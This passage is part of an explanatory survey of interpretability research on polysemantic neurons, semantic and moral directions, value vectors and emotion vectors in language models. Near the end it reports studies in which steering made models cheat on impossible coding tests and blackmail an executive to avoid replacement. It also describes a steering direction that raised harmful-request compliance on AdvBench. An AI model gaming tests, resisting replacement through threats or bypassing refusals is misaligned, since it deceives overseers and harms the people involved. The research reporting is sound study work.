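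Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The term is close to "polysemous", which describes a word with several meanings, and the two phenomena can look alike in an experiment. If a neuron responds to "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about loans, it may be combining two concepts or just responding to the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often the second explanation applies. They took 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion weights. For each word they compared the neuron activity in pairs of sentences, varying whether the sentences shared the word and whether they shared the meaning. The order of the results was the same in every model:

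| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | most overlap | second most |
| **Different word** | third most | least overlap |

So two sentences that share the word "bank" but not its meaning produce more similar activity than two sentences that use synonyms. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a share of the full range:

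$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{overlap from same word} - \text{overlap from same meaning}}{\text{highest overlap} - \text{lowest overlap}}$$

In GPT-2, this ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers. This agrees with Minegishi and colleagues' finding, by a different method, that early layers mostly encode which word is present and later layers increasingly encode what it means.

The source of the overlap is less clear. The lookup table's lists already give a ratio of 0.71 to 0.88 before any layer has processed them. Ait Hou and Hwa take the comparison as confirmation that the layers do more than pass on what the table supplied, but their own test requires a higher ratio inside the network than in the table, and in GPT-2 it is mostly lower. The simpler reading is that the table's list supplies the word's identity, which fades as the layers add context.

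The information that distinguishes a word's senses is concentrated in a small group of neurons. Fewer than 1% responded very differently to a word's two senses. A probe that used only those neurons identified the sense with 91% accuracy in GPT-2, while a probe limited to neurons that responded similarly to both senses did no better than chance. The model's predictions also depend on the selective neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa disabled the neurons for one sense of each word, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Disabling the neurons for the other sense had a similar but weaker effect.

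Counts of polysemantic neurons are therefore too high, but it is hard to say by how much. About 57% of the input pairs in this dataset that made a neuron look mixed simply shared a word. Yet when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for this, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the apparently mixed neurons in GPT-2 stopped looking mixed. They regard this result as a lower bound because the correction covers just the 50 clearest word detectors for each word.

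Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features that were active on ambiguous words responded similarly to both senses, and making the dictionary four times as large did not help. One GPT-2 feature responded to 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on almost half of all inputs. Its automatically generated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but steering the model with this feature would have changed much else as well.

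### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish the standard view, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons can be understood directly and that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and calls each one a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

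This differs greatly from earlier results. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a very small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year could explain only about 1.7% of neurons. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and better-designed networks. It also proposes a different explanation for neurons that look mixed: recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then comes to respond to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

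Similarly, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarised an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining Inception v1. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to use the same neuron for unrelated things, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons instead, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Improving the architecture, without changing the size or training data, made nearly all the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. But these are image models, and a language model has to store an enormous number of mostly unrelated facts.

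The 90% figure is less certain because it comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata says it also depends on how weak a response must be before one ignores it and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Other researchers were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

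In November, the same company published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This matters because the weak activations are the ones that are hard to explain. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some really are polysemantic.

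They also tested the quality of written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. More impressively, they could use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

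inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. It does mean that a complete account of how a model predicted a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each of them is.

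Most earlier work studied what makes a neuron respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

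The "John" neuron has two jobs if we judge it by its inputs, but only one if we judge it by its output. That one job concerns a name that two very different Johns share, much as the word detectors of Ait Hou and Hwa respond to "bank" without distinguishing rivers from loans. A reader who knew only that this neuron was active would have to look at other neurons to find out which John the text was about.

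Neurons also have some practical value, whichever theory is right. In tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions steered models about as well as directions trained for the purpose, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The two sides may be talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much interference. The sizes of the parts make this plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. They all write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had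 exactly one meaning, the directions they add to the stream could not all be at right angles. The arithmetic of overlapping directions would still apply there, and probes, steering and most sparse autoencoders work on the stream.

### Related meanings share directions

The overlaps between directions in a real network are not all accidental. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on dozens of scales, such as warm–cold and soft–hard. The answers depended largely on whether something is good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

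Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in the lookup tables of three Gemma 3 models. To get a direction for kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's list of numbers from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. They did the same for 27 other scales and measured where 301 words fell on each. The correlation between these positions and ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

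Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales. If the scales had been unrelated, three dimensions would have accounted for only slightly more than 3/28, or 11%. The three dimensions resembled those psychologists had found in people. However, about half of the variation lies outside them, and the scales measure broad associations. Knowing that a word is good, strong and passive is not enough to tell whether it means "mountain" or "grandmother". These associations are also present before the model processes any context.

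The overlap has consequences for steering. Suppose someone moves a word's list $w$ by an amount $c$ along one scale's direction $d_f$. Its position on another scale $g$ changes as well:

$$(w + c\,d_f)\cdot d_g = w\cdot d_g + c\cos(d_f, d_g)$$

The last term would be negligible for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because their cosine is around 0.016, but it can be large for related scales. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate winter with "kind" rather than "cruel". Across scales, the size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine between the directions, though the relationship was weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

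Engineers can remove much of this overlap with a mathematical adjustment called whitening, which makes steering more precise. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening also reduced agreement with human ratings by about 20%. Part of what the models had learned about "kind" was that people apply the word to the same things they call beautiful and soft.

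## How are moral ideas and values arranged inside a model?

To look for values inside a model, researchers sort whole replies or short scenarios by the values they express, then compute a direction in activation space for each value. Whole texts work better than word lists because a reply can prioritize ambition or caution without using either word. Researchers can then check whether the directions relate to each other the way psychologists say human values do.

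### How to make a value vector

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest methods. The team took questions that people had asked chatbots and had a model answer them. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled whether each reply expressed a given value, such as achievement. On a sample of 300 items, its labels matched those of human judges 91.5% of the time.

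The team then chose a layer and averaged the residual-stream activations over all the tokens in each reply. This gives one list of numbers, $\bar a(r)$, for each reply $r$. The value vector is the average over the set $E$ of replies that express the value, minus the average over the set $U$ of replies that do not:

$$v = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E}\bar a(r) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r \in U}\bar a(r)$$

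Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Three replies that express achievement have activations (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), and three replies that don't express it have activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (3, 0). The second number varied between replies but had nothing to do with achievement, and the subtraction removed it.

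Like a probe, though, the vector can capture whatever regularly appears with its label. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the reply that expresses achievement answers a question about getting a higher salary, and the reply without it answers someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity. Achievement comes up more often in talk about work, so the vector may partly represent work.

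In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. The texts that expressed it often mentioned "digital" and "financial" matters, and 22 of their 25 most frequent words were missing from the other set's top 25. A vector made from these texts could easily represent computer security instead of the value. The team therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that the people in it acted on the opposite value, while the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. The number of unshared words fell from 22 to 8, and those 8 included "safe" and "peace", which do concern the value.

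Even the matched texts did not produce vectors that perfectly isolated each value. Jin and colleagues looked at which words each vector makes more likely in Llama 3 8B. These included "perseverance" for achievement and "indulge" for hedonism. For security, they included both "diligence" and "Installing", so that vector probably still partly represented computer security.

Jin and colleagues used a probe's weights as the vector, while Han and colleagues subtracted averages. A direction that works well for detecting a value is not necessarily the best one for changing it. When Han and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the probes separated the two sets of replies very well, with an F1 of about 0.95, but steering with the probe's weights raised the target value's score by 1.72 points on a six-point scale, compared with 2.41 for the difference of averages.

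### Six kinds of moral concern

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A later version adds liberty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses moral sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from hand-written examples, 40 for each of the six foundations. Each sentence has a neutral partner of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, to tell the moral sentences from their partners.

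Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences. All six probes could have picked up one general signal for "this is about morality", or each could have picked up a separate, unrelated signal. The angles between the probes' directions distinguish these cases, because the cosines would be near 1 for a single signal and near 0 for unrelated signals.

At layer 7, the average cosine between pairs of the six directions was 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees), and every pair fell between 0.19 and 0.33. So the directions are mostly separate but share a common part.

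An experiment's design can also produce a shared part. Suppose a researcher contrasts six kinds of sentence with the same pool of neutral sentences. Each direction is then roughly $a_i - n$, where $a_i$ comes from the sentences of kind $i$ and $n$ from the pool. If $n$ and all the $a_i$ are equally long and perpendicular to each other, every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, only because both contain $-n$. Reblitz-Richardson did this with six non-moral properties and got 0.53.

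Giving each sentence its own neutral partner avoids the problem. With these pairs, the six non-moral properties (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine of only 0.013, so the method does not account for the 0.26 for moral concerns.

But tense, formality and grammaticality have little in common, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Probes for six sports might share a direction too. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment lacks a comparison with sentences that are emotional but not moral. The result shows that the network represents the foundations as related, but not whether morality is the reason.

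The arrangement forms early in pretraining. Before training, the probes performed at chance and the average cosine between their directions was 0.06. By step 5,000, accuracy was 97% and the cosine had peaked at 0.34. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 while accuracy hardly changed, so the directions gradually moved apart after the probes could already separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Since this is a base model, it learned the distinctions from predicting text.

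### When two concerns conflict

In one of Reblitz-Richardson's 300 dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony. The case sets care against authority. Claude wrote 20 such dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, again with neutral partners. A separate probe for each pair gave a unit-length direction $d$.

If the network represents this kind of dilemma partly through its two concerns, $d$ should lie partly in the plane that the care and authority directions span. The measure is the squared length of the part of $d$ that lies in that plane:

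$$S = \|\text{proj}_{\text{care, authority}}(d)\|^2$$

It is 1 if $d$ lies in the plane and 0 if $d$ is at right angles to the plane. The average across the 15 pairs was 0.118, taking each pair at its best layer. The average was 0.044 for planes made from two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. Dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more alike, with an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for the others.

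The two concerns contributed almost equally, 49% to 51% on average. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between them and not a verdict on it. The nearly equal shares suggest that neither concern dominates. But the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would not have shown whether the model also represented a verdict on the nurse. Detecting that would take a probe trained on dilemmas that people had labelled by who was right.

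About 88% of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this part partly to features of conflict, such as weighing one thing against another, and partly to style, because the dilemmas read like stories and the single-concern sentences read like plain statements. The experiment does not separate the effect of conflict from the effect of style.

### Where moral features appear

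*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with between 7 billion and 70 billion weights, half of them base models. It used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. The study also included control scenarios in which someone merely breaks a social convention, because a direction that separates cruelty from bad manners must detect more than rule-breaking.

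They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, but only modestly. In the median base model, a post about authority scored higher than a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from the best layer for each foundation. The near-perfect scores on Reblitz-Richardson's matched sentences are therefore a poor guide to how clearly moral concerns stand out in ordinary writing.

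Yu and colleagues compared the moral directions with the features of sparse autoencoders at every fourth layer to find out what the directions consist of. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest features matched the directions best in the middle of the network, at layer 19 in the base model and layer 15 in the chat model. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the match was good at layer 3, poor from layers 7 to 15, and best at layer 23. In the larger Qwen3-30B, the match was best at layer 39, near the end.

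These peaks are hard to compare because the models' autoencoders were trained on different text and with different rules for how many features could be active. Even the two versions of Llama had different autoencoders. The results also depend on the measure. In the chat version of Llama, the Reddit posts separated mainly in the last few layers, well after the features had peaked, although part of that increase in separation comes from activations growing with depth.

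Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label the ten features closest to each direction and told it not to force a moral reading. In the Llama chat model, "care" had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In the base model, one "care" feature responded to early childhood and looking after children, and another to safety policy. "Authority" included government regulation and descriptions of people's roles in a hierarchy. So a single word in the theory covers several things that the network can represent separately. The researchers found no clear feature for loyalty.

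Steering a model along these directions changed what it wrote. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest response on the same questionnaire, so the effect looks somewhat larger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. Steering with only the ten features closest to the direction also worked, and in 17 of 20 cases it worked better than using the full direction.

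### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz's theory makes more detailed predictions than moral foundations theory because it arranges ten values in a circle. In order, they are universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, while values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone has to give up some safety to choose their own path. If a model had learned this arrangement, its vectors for neighbouring values should be similar, and its vectors for opposed values should point in different directions.

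Jin and colleagues compared their ten vectors in Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. Values from the same part of the circle had similar vectors, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. They concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with people's.

A simpler explanation may be that all ten vectors share a component for acting on principle, much as the six moral directions share one, because each vector contrasts people who act on a value with people who act against it. If that component is large enough, it would make even opposed values look alike. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires because some people rate every value highly, so they subtract each person's average rating. Subtracting the average of the ten vectors would show whether security and self-direction then point in opposite directions.

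Later results fit the theory better. *Steering Geometry* (2026), which divides values more finely, into 20, reports high cosines between compatible values and low or negative cosines between conflicting ones. A low cosine is weaker evidence for the theory than a negative one, because it means only that the two vectors are unrelated.

Jin and colleagues also steered Llama 2 with their vectors. Three human judges found that its answers put the target value first 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when the team simply asked the model to play someone with that value. But steering lowered the model's average test score from 0.476 to 0.272 on four subjects unrelated to the values. The team then added a separate classifier that switched the steering on only when a question concerned values, which brought the score back to 0.455.

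### Values a model shows and values it is asked for

A chat model may put security first because its training made that likely, or because the user told it to. Han and colleagues asked whether the model uses the same internal directions in both cases. They collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer them twice, first with no instruction about values and then with an instruction that assigned it a value, such as stimulation, and defined it. They wrote 500 versions of the instruction for each value so that the results would not depend on one wording.

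This gave two vectors for each value, one unprompted and one prompted. They overlapped but were not the same. To test what is left without the overlap, Han and colleagues removed from the prompted vector $v_p$ the part that lies along the unprompted vector $v_u$:

$$v_{p \perp u} = v_p - \frac{v_p \cdot v_u}{v_u \cdot v_u}\, v_u$$

If $v_u$ is (1, 0) and $v_p$ is (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (0, 0.8). They did the same the other way round.

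They then added each vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered Schwartz's questionnaire. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score on a six-point scale. All the vectors came from replies in English.

| Vector added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |
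| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.56 | +0.87 | +1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.99 | +1.96 | +1.89 | +1.96 |

The complete vectors worked in every language, so they can't just represent English words. But this did not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors raised scores by only about 0.4 in Korean, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 in English. In the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, they raised scores by 0.7 to 0.8 in English but lowered them by about 1.6 in Korean.

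With the overlap removed, the prompted vector kept much more of its effect than the unprompted one. But this advantage nearly disappeared when Qwen2.5-7B answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The remaining part of the prompted vector raised these scores by an average of 0.52 across the five languages, compared with 0.48 for the remaining part of the unprompted vector. Some of the prompted vector's strength therefore seems specific to choosing questionnaire options.

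The vectors also changed behaviour outside questionnaires. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record how a player treats others, the prompted vector for power made Qwen2.5-7B seek power 11.3% more and commit 12.3% more ethical violations. The unprompted power vector had a similar but smaller effect. Both benevolence vectors reduced power-seeking and ethical violations.

#### The shared part

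For each value, Han and colleagues found the direction that the prompted and unprompted vectors have most in common, then looked for neurons whose outputs point along it. Amplifying these shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average across the five languages. Amplifying neurons specific to the prompted vector raised scores by 0.86, and amplifying those specific to the unprompted vector raised them by 0.39. Many of the shared neurons responded to general ideas, such as risk and safety in institutions for some of the security neurons.

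The shared directions also roughly followed the order of Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the ten directions, and the values formed clusters there that matched the four broad groups of Schwartz's circle. Principal component analysis, the method used here, normally subtracts the average first, which may be why opposed values separated more clearly than in Jin and colleagues' comparison. The directions along which the prompted and unprompted vectors differ did not form a circle.

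#### The unprompted part

The part specific to the unprompted vectors makes replies more varied. After removing the overlap between the unprompted and prompted vectors, Han and colleagues found that 40% of the two-word sequences in the steered replies were distinct for the unprompted vectors and 20% for the prompted ones. With the complete vectors, the figures were 36% and 34%. Steering towards achievement with the unprompted vector produced words like "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals". Similarly, the neurons specific to unprompted achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even where nobody mentioned achievement.

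#### The prompted part

For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one. The differences resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, so much of what an instruction adds is the same whichever value it names.

The way the vectors were made suggests that this common part is obedience to the instruction. In the prompted condition, every reply came with an instruction to express the value, so the replies that expressed it were also the ones that obeyed. Subtracting the other replies therefore leaves a mixture of the value and obedience.

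A test by Han and colleagues on harmful requests supports this reading. They gave the models such requests with instructions to comply, then steered along the average of the ten differences. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along the same direction also made the models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation. It hardly helped with strict data formatting, which the models seemed unable to do well in the first place. A value vector made by asking a model to play a role therefore probably also contains some general tendency to follow instructions.

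### Did the theories come from the model or from the labels?

A researcher can compute a direction for almost any label by collecting examples of it. Finding six directions for six moral foundations, or ten for ten values, is therefore weak evidence that the network organizes morality into those categories. The relations between the directions are a better test, because the choice of labels does not determine them.

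Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group, which protects individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, which binds people together. In Reblitz-Richardson's model, the average cosine similarity at layer 7 was 0.265 within these groups and 0.26 between them, so the grouping made almost no difference. Liberty was closer to loyalty and authority than to care or fairness, perhaps because people often discuss freedom and obedience together. The test was weak because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted split would rank first by chance one time in ten. But it never ranked above fourth at any layer.

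Yu and colleagues' larger sample also goes against the prediction. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as the theory predicts, but the models hardly distinguished them. Yu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards compliance may have drawn fairness, loyalty and authority together. But fairness was already closer to authority in six of the seven base models, so assistant training can't be the main cause.

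The two groups are not stable in people either. Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others in which the relations between foundations varied between societies. The mismatch is therefore a reason not to assume the theory's grouping when studying a model, but it is little evidence about whether the theory is right about people.

Reblitz-Richardson also sorted the activations for moral sentences into clusters without using the labels. On a scale where 1 means the clusters match the foundations and 0 means they match no better than chance, the best result was 0.03. A probe can find the foundations in the activations, but the activations differ mainly in other ways.

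The directions also depend heavily on the examples used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. The two directions for care had a cosine of 0.19, and those for authority 0.07. Both are well above the 0.016 typical of random directions in a model this wide. But directions for different foundations, computed by the same method from the same set of sentences, had an average cosine of about 0.41. Five scenarios per foundation give a noisy estimate, which explains some of the disagreement. Still, the source of the sentences seems to have affected the directions at least as much as the moral concern did.

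In a harder test of Schwartz's circle, Han and colleagues found that their ten shared directions fitted his arrangement significantly better than random baselines did. A good match is unlikely to be luck, because ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to help programs detect values in text, also includes a circle with the values in random order, which is a suitable control for such claims.

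Part of this match could come from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini used Schwartz's definitions, which overlap for neighbouring values. For instance, the definitions of benevolence and universalism both mention the welfare of others. If GPT-4o-mini often gave both labels to the same reply, the two vectors would be similar regardless of what the network had learned about values. Having people label the replies, and making each vector from a separate set of them, would rule out this explanation.

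Researchers can also start without a theory of values. In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a representation of values on the answers of eight models without assigning the answers to named values. They used it to compare models across 25 languages. Their method uses the models' written answers, not their activations, and someone still has to decide which answers are relevant to values.

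## Are the learned concepts more than patterns of words?

A network can have separate directions for care, security and the two senses of "bank", and those directions can change what it writes. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that the network has learned only which words go together, and nothing about what they stand for.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known case for this view. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

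$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. A system trained only to predict text is given expressions but never intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn how the two are paired, however much text it is trained on.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and has no way to work out what would help.

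Chatbots now answer the bear question easily, but this does not refute the argument. People have written a lot about bears, and an octopus that had read all of it could pass on their advice without knowing what a bear is. A good answer is evidence of understanding only if we know something about how the model reached it.

### Meaning from relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning doesn't have to be a link between a word and a thing. They favour an account that philosophers call conceptual role, in which much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Nobody can touch a prime number, for example, but people know what "prime" means because they know what follows from a number being prime and what would rule it out.

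Text is full of such relations, so a network could learn them by predicting text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can tell from a network's architecture, training data or training objective whether it has learned them, because a conceptual role depends on how the network's internal states relate to each other. Finding out therefore requires examining those states.

The dispute is partly testable. If a network has only stored which words occur together, its internal representations should change with the wording. If it has something like concepts, those representations should change when the text describes a different situation in nearly the same words, and altering one concept inside the network should alter the conclusions that depend on it.

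### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that the model was told to write without the emotion's name or a direct synonym. These directions are a good test case because the characters had to show the emotion through what they did, said and noticed. The team averaged activations only from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

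They then recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which those activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. These directions are unlikely to represent emotion, so the team subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. The main results also held without this step.

In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the dose, which is either 1000 mg or 8000 mg. In the early layers, the emotion readings for the two versions did not clearly differ. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for 8000 mg, and the gap was large at the last token before the model's reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the higher reading reflects the danger of the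 dose rather than the user's tone.

Large doses of Tylenol and words of alarm surely occur together in the training text, so a sceptic could say that the model has learned only a pattern of words. But a pattern that connects a drug, a quantity and a harm, and that overrides the cheerful words around it, is already close to what Piantadosi and Hill mean by a conceptual role.

The results of two other tests are hard to explain by word association alone. When a user wrote about "not feeling" an emotion, the early layers responded much as they did to "feeling" it, but the reading for that emotion fell almost to zero by the late layers. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the reading for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

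Some of the study's findings do not help decide whether the learned concepts are more than patterns of words. The two main dimensions of the emotion vectors matched people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.66. But Sofroniew and colleagues found this unsurprising, and expected that a much simpler model of word similarity might show the same structure.

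#### Effects on behaviour

As described earlier, adding these vectors changed which activities the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence misbehaviour. They gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so it had to either admit failure or cheat. As they moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In a role-play where the model could threaten an executive to avoid being replaced, adding "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, although these runs used an earlier version of the model.

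The programming transcripts are evidence against the sceptical explanation that the "desperate" vector makes desperate words more likely and the model then continues a desperate-sounding text in the usual way. When the team added "desperate", the model cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. Subtracting "calm", however, did produce visible agitation, including outbursts in capital letters. A simple contrast between good and bad moods does not explain the results either, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common.

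#### What the study does not claim

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. They also list ways the patterns differ from human emotion. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The model also uses the same patterns to represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and characters in a story, and it has no body.

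The team looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character's stated emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. The probe did far better than chance on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may not need a lasting state, because attention lets it use earlier tokens whenever an emotion becomes relevant again.

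### From abstract values to particular cases

A sceptic who thinks a model knows "curiosity" only as a word that tends to appear near certain other words would expect the model to discuss curiosity fluently but fail to connect it with children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in the attic. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in six open models with 3 to 9 billion weights.

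Zhang and colleagues chose ten values, including patriotism, equality, courage and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated sentences. The researchers had a language model briefly explain each sentence, then had GPT-4o score each word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. They trained probes to predict these scores from activations, so the probes learned only from general statements, such as the claim that patriotism can unite people from diverse backgrounds.

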